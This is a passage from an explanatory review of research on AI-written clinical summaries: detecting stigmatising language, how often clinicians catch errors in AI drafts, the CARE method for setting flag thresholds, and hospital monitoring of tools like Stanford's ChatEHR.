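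But the fine-tuned GatorTron scored 0.66 on the Boston discharge summaries, which cover many specialties. The paper calls this a 44% drop, though a fall from 0.96 to 0.66 is 31%. The best prompted model fell to 0.62, so the fine-tuned model's lead shrank to 0.04. When the researchers trained GatorTron on the Boston passages instead, it scored 0.80 on those and 0.71 on the obstetric ones.

The researchers conclude that a change of specialty matters more than a change of hospital, but their comparison can't separate the two because both changed at once. Their conclusion is plausible, since "difficult" in an obstetric note often describes a birth. They also chose the passages differently. In Boston they took five for each of the 55 terms, while in New York they took a random sample from notes in which 13 of the terms never appeared. The model may have failed partly because some of the words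 it was tested on were absent from its training data.

### Who decides what is stigmatising

All of these scores measure agreement with somebody's labels. Raters can agree closely when they judge short passages and have practised together. On the sentences Chen and colleagues used, the average kappa between two raters was above 0.9. Xue and colleagues refined their definitions until their own kappa was above 0.8. Judging whole notes seems harder, since the PDSQI-9 physicians disagreed about source notes.

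A high kappa shows that raters apply a definition consistently, but other researchers may define the term differently. Sethi and colleagues took quotation marks as a possible sign that a word was the patient's own, so they labelled a note with the phrase "stinking drunk" as neutral. Xavier and colleagues list quotation marks among the ways clinicians express disbelief. A model trained on Sethi and colleagues' labels could treat quotation marks as a reason not to flag a sentence, and so miss the sarcasm in a note that says a man had "trouble" getting to the pharmacy.

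Some labels seem doubtful. "Alcoholic cirrhosis" is one of the most common stigmatising terms in Sethi's data, but it is also a long-established name for the disease. In Landi's data, a passage in which a wife reports that her husband is "increasingly argumentative" is labelled neutral because the clinician was only passing on her words, but it may still make the next doctor think less of him.

Patients rarely help decide which language is labelled stigmatising. Landi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect only the clinician's view, and in Xue's study two of the researchers labelled the notes. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes a planned system for home nursing that will start from interviews with nurses and patients about terms to avoid. Patients might object to phrases that clinicians consider routine, or not mind some that researchers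 have listed. Without labels from patients, nobody can tell how often a detector finds the wording that offends them.

### Tests on AI-written text

All the accuracy figures above come from notes that people wrote. Of these detectors, only Zhou and colleagues' word list has had a large test on AI-written text. That test gives no recall or precision figures because nobody checked which matches were really stigmatising. Chen and colleagues suggest using their detector to filter AI scribes' notes, but they have not tried it.

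Human ratings of bias in summaries don't test how well software recognises it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians thought bias was rare in both kinds of summary. The patients were simulated, so their records may have contained little of the stigmatising wording that builds up in real ones.

No one seems to have published a measure of how accurately any program finds stigmatising language in AI-written summaries of real records. The results for human notes may not apply to these summaries, which are shorter and give a detector less context. Their wording may also be more uniform, which could make detection easier. If a summariser rarely uses stigmatising language, precision will also be low, for the same reason as in Wisconsin.

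### Flagging and rewriting

Software can flag stigmatising wording for a clinician or replace it, and the planned home nursing system is meant to do both. To be flagged, the phrase itself has to be identified. Xavier's models returned only a "yes" for a whole note, which leaves the reviewer to search for the phrase.

Rewriting looks more convenient, but it can hide an omission. The table shows two ways to rewrite the phrase about the invented patient's diuretics.

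| Version | Invented wording | Stigmatising? | Gives the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | "Noncompliant with diuretics" | Yes | No |
| Rewritten from the summary alone | "Has not taken diuretics regularly" | No | No |
| Rewritten with the source record | "Has not taken diuretics regularly because the pharmacy is a two-hour bus journey away" | No | Yes |

The rewrite from the summary alone is neutral and accurate, and a stigma detector would not flag it. But it still omits the bus journey, so the family doctor has no reason to arrange delivery. Huang and colleagues' rule that a rewrite must add nothing to the note guards against hallucinations, but it would lead to this version.

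OmitEHR would not report the missing bus journey either, because the summary partly covers that sentence of the record.

In this case an automatic rewrite could be worse than a flag. A clinician who sees "noncompliant" flagged may open the record to find out why the man missed his tablets, but the rewritten phrase, "has not taken diuretics regularly", gives less reason to look.

Software that rewrites stigmatising language should have access to the source record, and someone should check whatever it adds. If the record gives no reason why a patient didn't take his diuretics, a model might still write that he "was unable to" take them, which sounds kinder but invents a cause.

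## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review a draft, and do flags help?

Clinicians probably miss most of the errors in the AI drafts they review. In an experiment with planted errors, physicians found about a quarter to a third of them. Flags point reviewers to more of the missing facts, but nobody has yet shown that they make the finished summary more accurate.

Hospitals depend heavily on clinicians' review of drafts. Fox and colleagues note that the usual reassurance about ambient scribes is that a clinician signs every note. The signature protects the patient only if the clinician reads the note closely and can tell what is wrong with it.

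Clinicians are sometimes in a very good position to catch an error because they remember what happened. Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A doctor who made that decision minutes earlier has a fair chance of noticing the mistake, whereas a doctor reading a summary of 300 notes by other people has no memory of the events to check it against.

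### What clinicians correct

Doctors who use AI scribes report often finding errors. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, including 141 who were using these tools. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant.

The survey can't show how many errors the doctors missed. But if a scribe makes a mistake in roughly one note in three, as in Fox and colleagues' audit, a doctor who corrects one note in ten is signing many notes that contain mistakes. Some of those doctors may have a better scribe, or have seen the errors and decided they weren't worth fixing.

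Clinicians seem to avoid the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to check AI-written replies to patients for errors. The error rate was 60% lower in the drafts that clinicians used (0.27 errors per draft against 0.69). However, a larger share of the errors in those drafts were subtle failures of clinical reasoning. For example, a reply might read well but fail to direct the patient to more urgent care or explain what to do if the symptoms got worse.

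Editing also changes how certain a note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared scribe drafts with clinicians' final notes. When clinicians replaced a passage, they added hedging (words that express uncertainty) more often than they removed it. This could correct drafts that state a suspicion as a diagnosis. But some hedges, such as "apparently", can cast doubt on the patient, and clinicians' edits add more stigmatising terms than they remove.

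### Errors planted in drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients so they could count how many the reviewing physicians missed. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the wrong statements and about the same share of the omissions.

The result for omissions is surprising, because model judges are much worse at detecting omissions than wrong statements. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also states that physicians find missing information harder to detect than hallucinations, though it didn't measure this. One possible explanation is that a message to a patient is short and answers a particular question, so a doctor knows roughly what it should contain. A doctor who opens an unfamiliar patient's chart summary has no reason to expect it to mention a lung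 nodule, so omissions are probably harder to catch in chart summaries than in Biro's messages.

If clinicians reviewed scribe notes about as well as those physicians reviewed messages, they would catch a quarter to a third of the errors. If 31.3% of drafts contained one error each, between 21% and 23% of signed notes would then still contain an error. This estimate is rough because it combines two different tasks, but it agrees with the vendor comparison by Bergman and colleagues, in which clinicians reported errors in about a quarter as many notes as an automated reviewer did.

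### Edited AI drafts at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) tested what happens when doctors edit AI drafts under time pressure. Small, Austrian and colleagues chose 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone, a New York health system. Clinicians had already written a hospital course for each admission, and Epic's tool, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, produced another.

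Ten residents edited these texts without being told who had written them. They had 10 minutes to read a patient's record and 3 minutes to edit each version, aiming for a hospital course that was complete, concise, easy to follow and free of false statements. The residents changed less of the AI text (31.5% against 44.8%) and changed its meaning less (2.4% against 4.9%, by a measure based on a clinical language model).

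Eight senior physicians, also blinded, then compared the two edited versions. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons. They rated the AI-based versions as more complete, but less free of false statements:

| Which edited version was freer of false statements? | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 129 | 64.5% |
| The one that began as a clinician's text | 52 | 26.0% |
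| The one that began as an AI draft | 19 | 9.5% |

In 43 of the 52 comparisons that favoured the clinician's text, the physicians thought it was only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. The tool had to work from summaries of summaries to fit the models' input limits, so a newer model should get fewer dates wrong.

Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. That may be partly right, given the ratings for completeness, but residents would also edit less if they overlooked false statements.

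The study also can't show how many errors the residents missed. The senior physicians saw only the edited versions, and they compared them instead of counting errors. The drafts may have contained many false statements, most of which the residents removed, or only a few, which they left in. The edited AI versions were also about 30 words longer, which gave them more room for mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the time limit may have been tighter than on a normal working day.

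### Automation bias

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, published by Becker's, describes automation bias as the tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes. For the invented patient, a doctor with this bias might accept "with diabetes" because the rest of the sentence is right and the whole summary reads well. The doctor might also stop searching the record because the summary looks finished, and miss the nodule. Small told Becker's that busy people are especially prone to this bias because copying and pasting is so easy.

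The NYU results are consistent with automation bias but don't establish it. The residents didn't know which texts came from a model, though some may have recognised the style. If they trusted the texts too much, it may have been because the writing was fluent rather than because they believed computers are reliable. They may also have missed errors because three minutes is very little time.

A cleaner experiment would give all reviewers the same text with the same errors, tell half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that a model did, and compare how many errors each group caught. NYU has planned a different trial that gives the tool to only some clinicians. That trial would show whether notes get better or worse overall, which matters more to a hospital than the exact cause.

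After the study, NYU linked each fact in the AI summary to its source note, but a clinician who trusts a sentence has little reason to click the link. A flag might work better because it marks the sentences that need checking.

### How CARE sets the threshold for a flag

Error-detection software usually gives each sentence a score and flags those that pass a threshold, which someone has to choose. Flagging too few sentences lets errors through, while flagging too many saves the reviewer no work. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed *CARE* to set the threshold from labelled examples so that the rate of missed errors stays below a limit the hospital chooses.

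Common ways of choosing a threshold don't control that rate. With a limit of 15%, the rate exceeded the limit in 22 of the 30 combinations of data, scoring method and error type tested when thresholds were chosen for the best F1 score.

CARE looks for hallucinations by having GPT-5-mini rate each summary sentence five times as supported (1 point), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), then averaging the ratings. If the invented summary's first sentence got three ratings of 0 and two of 0.5, its score would be 0.2. CARE flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold $\lambda$.

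The hospital needs $n$ example summaries in which somebody has already marked the hallucinations. For any threshold, let $R$ be the share of these summaries that contain at least one hallucination without a flag. CARE uses the lowest threshold, which gives the fewest flags, that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit the hospital has chosen. If $k$ of the $n$ summaries contain an unflagged hallucination, the left side is just $(k+1)/(n+1)$. In effect, CARE adds the next patient's summary to the examples and assumes the worst about it. For 350 examples and a limit of 15%,

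$$\frac{k+1}{351} \le 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le 51.65$$

so at most 51 of the 350 may contain an unflagged hallucination. Simply taking 15% of 350 would allow 52, so the correction hardly matters here. It matters a lot with few examples. With only five, the left side can't fall below 1/6, or 16.7%, and no threshold satisfies the rule.

The counts in this table are invented to show how the choice works.

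| Threshold | Example summaries with an unflagged hallucination | $(k+1)/351$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74 | 21.4% | Misses too many |
| 0.4 | 49 | 14.2% | Chosen |
| 0.6 | 31 | 9.1% | Meets the limit but raises more flags |

The rule works if new summaries come from the same population as the examples, because a new summary is then no more likely than any example to contain an unflagged hallucination. Bedi and colleagues repeatedly split their data at random into examples and test documents, and between 5.7% and 12.8% of test summaries contained an unflagged hallucination, depending on the type of document.

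A 15% limit would let about one summary in seven reach the reader with an unmarked hallucination. The researchers call it a moderate target rather than a clinical recommendation. Lowering it to 5% would allow at most 16 of the 350 examples to fail, but the reviewer would see more flags.

### Why the two omission thresholds must be set together

For omissions, CARE shows the reviewer only the source sentences that pass two thresholds, one for importance and one for missing coverage. The limit also changes from the share of documents with any failure to the average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to show.

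A coverage threshold spares the reviewer from reading facts the summary already contains, but adding it after setting the importance threshold can push the number of missed omissions over the limit. Suppose a set of records has 100 omissions, and the importance threshold hides 15, the most allowed. If the coverage threshold then hides 17 of the remaining 85 because the judge wrongly marks them as covered, CARE misses 32.

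When Bedi and colleagues tried this on real data, the share of omissions missed rose above 15% for all five document types and reached 49.8% for hospital courses.

CARE therefore tests pairs of thresholds from a grid of 441, starting with the most permissive pair, which shows the reviewer every sentence. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the examples give enough evidence that the share of missed omissions is within the limit. CARE stops at the first pair that fails, then picks the passing pair that gives the reviewer the least to read. The researchers fix the order in advance because a few of the 441 pairs would probably look good by luck.

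This test needs at least 19 labelled documents for a limit of 15% at 95% confidence. If CARE missed nothing in $n$ documents, the test would reach its smallest possible p-value, $0.85^n$, which first drops below 0.05 at $n = 19$.

The coverage ratings give half a point for facts that the summary partly contains. CARE could therefore show a reviewer the sentence about the invented patient's bus journey, which OmitEHR would not report. Whether CARE showed it would depend on the thresholds and on how important the judge rated the journey.

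### How much the reviewer has to read

The table gives the results for medical records with both limits at 15%. The percentages in brackets are shares of all sentences in the source or the summary.

| Type of document | Source sentences shown as possible omissions | Summary sentences flagged as possible hallucinations | Average share of omissions not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.1 (26%) | 1.2 (24%) | 2.0% |
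| Consultations | 15.2 (29%) | 3.7 (14%) | 5.7% |
| Hospital courses | 71.4 (62%) | 2.3 (14%) | 10.4% |
| Long discharge records | 235.8 (66%) | 8.1 (23%) | 9.1% |

The hallucination flags look manageable, although many are false alarms. For omissions, the workload depends on the length of the source. The two sentences shown from a radiology report take a few seconds to read, but the 236 shown from a longer patient record take about 15 minutes, assuming 15 words a sentence and a normal reading speed. Reading the whole record would take about 22 minutes, so the doctor would save about seven minutes but still read two-thirds of it. About 19% of the sentences shown from these longer records also repeat something already shown.

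Bedi and colleagues suggest that better scoring models would help, but most of the workload seems to come from how they define an omission. GPT-5 labelled 61% of the sentences in the long discharge records as important and missing. That is about 219 sentences per record, too many to include in summaries that averaged 36 sentences. Even a perfect detector would have to show the reviewer roughly 186 of them to stay within the 15% limit. Counting only missing facts that could change the next clinician's decisions would probably reduce the reading far more than a better model would.

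The broad definition also weakens the protection, because every omission counts equally. CARE could fail to show the lung nodule but show 200 minor details, and still meet its target. Between 56% and 94% of the longer documents had at least one omission that CARE didn't show.

### Seventy-five reviews with and without flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether the flags help people. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of consultation notes and hospital courses, 38 without CARE and 37 with it. In each review, they highlighted important facts missing from the summary and then edited it. The study used GPT-5's labels to decide which omissions were real.

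| Share of omissions | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |

The reviews took just over 11 minutes with or without the flags.

Without help, the clinicians found half of the omissions, doing better than the physicians in Biro's experiment. But these clinicians knew that finding omissions was their task, so they probably searched harder than a doctor who has to sign a summary before the next appointment.

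The rise to 79.0% overstates how much clinicians' detection improved, because it counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The rest of the rise came from the 18.7% of omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician didn't highlight. Perhaps the clinician saw no need to highlight a sentence that already had a flag, disagreed that it was important, or didn't read it.

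CARE's flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, well below the roughly 89% it found in the main tests on these types of document. The clinicians found another 22.3% that CARE hadn't flagged, so reviewing only the flags would be a mistake.

The edited summaries, however, showed no clear benefit from CARE. When the researchers rechecked them with software, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE. The clinicians also corrected hallucinated sentences at similar rates whether or not the sentences were flagged. With only three clinicians, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Its results still show why researchers should measure the finished summary as well as what appeared on the reviewer's screen.

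### Limits of the guarantee

CARE's limits apply to the average document, not to each patient or group. Suppose one patient in ten needs an interpreter, and CARE misses 60% of the omissions in those patients' summaries but only 10% in everyone else's. The average is

$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.15$$

and CARE meets its target, although it does badly for the patients who need an interpreter. A hospital could set separate thresholds for each group, but it would need enough labelled examples from each one.

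The guarantee also depends on the labels. With thresholds set from GPT-5's labels, CARE flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians identified in 46 documents. It missed 6.7% of omissions from consultations according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other, and the second figure is above the limit. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 documents, but both clinicians read the same ones, so the difference shows how much the result depends on whose judgement of which facts are important the hospital adopts.

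GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may make some of the same mistakes, and a hallucination that both overlook counts as supported during testing. When the researchers simulated these shared mistakes, the proportion of summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27% for the long discharge records. A hospital can avoid this by having clinicians label the examples, which costs more. It would also have to repeat the process for each new type of document, because thresholds set on one type worked less reliably on others.

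CARE doesn't check wording, so a label like "noncompliant" could pass as supported. In principle, a hospital could set a threshold for a stigma detector in the same way, but it would first need a collection of AI-written summaries with the stigmatising phrases marked.

### Monitoring tools in use

Since reviewers miss errors, hospitals also need to check how a tool performs after they introduce it. Stanford does this for ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital tracks technical faults, the accuracy of the answers, and whether the tool saves time or improves care.

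Stanford keeps a set of cases with clinician-approved answers for fixed tasks, such as identifying patients who might be suitable for a hospice. It repeats the test on these cases whenever a vendor updates or retires a model. It also periodically extracts data again for some of the same patients, to detect changes in the records that could affect the results.

Open-ended questions are harder to monitor because nobody knows in advance what clinicians will ask. Summaries were the most common request, so Stanford checks a sample of them with a method based on VeriFact, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

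In 719 summaries from September to December 2025, the software found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. The July pilot produced similar averages (0.74 and 1.75). The true rates may be lower, because Gemini is instructed to reject any fact that needs outside knowledge to infer, which could include harmless medical paraphrases. The method is still useful for detecting changes over time if the judge stays the same, but it doesn't measure omissions or stigmatising language.

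About two-thirds (67.3%) of users' ratings for summarising requests were positive, even though half of the sampled summaries had several unsupported claims. Clinicians may have judged those errors unimportant, or not noticed them. The ratings may also be unrepresentative, because only about 5% of users gave any feedback.

Written comments are more informative than a thumbs down because a developer can more easily act on a specific problem. *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* (Liang, Colston and colleagues) describes another Stanford pilot, in which 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries over two months and commented on 124 of them. A language model split the comments into 331 pieces and sorted them by topic, and clinicians refined its categories. The clinicians liked the citations, but their comments showed that the tool had trouble with the order and timing of events.

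Clinicians may send less feedback once a tool becomes routine. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report that this happened at the university hospital in Brussels after its pilot ended, and they recommend adding automated monitoring to clinician feedback. Hospitals can also schedule reviews. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe drafted over two months. The rating form covered bias as well as hallucinations and omissions, so the review could catch wording problems that Stanford's automated check would miss.

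The same pilot used vendor figures to track how much of each draft physicians edited. Hospitals can collect this number easily, but it has the same weakness as in the NYU study. If editing falls from 30% to 15% over a year, the drafts may have improved, or physicians may have stopped reading them closely.

Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may check less as they get used to AI-written text, and suggest recording how often they open the source documents. UCSF's monitoring programme, which Yazdany leads, tracks automation bias and the loss of clinical skills, among other effects. A hospital could also test its reviewers directly a few times a year, using drafts with known errors as Biro and colleagues did, and count how many errors they catch.
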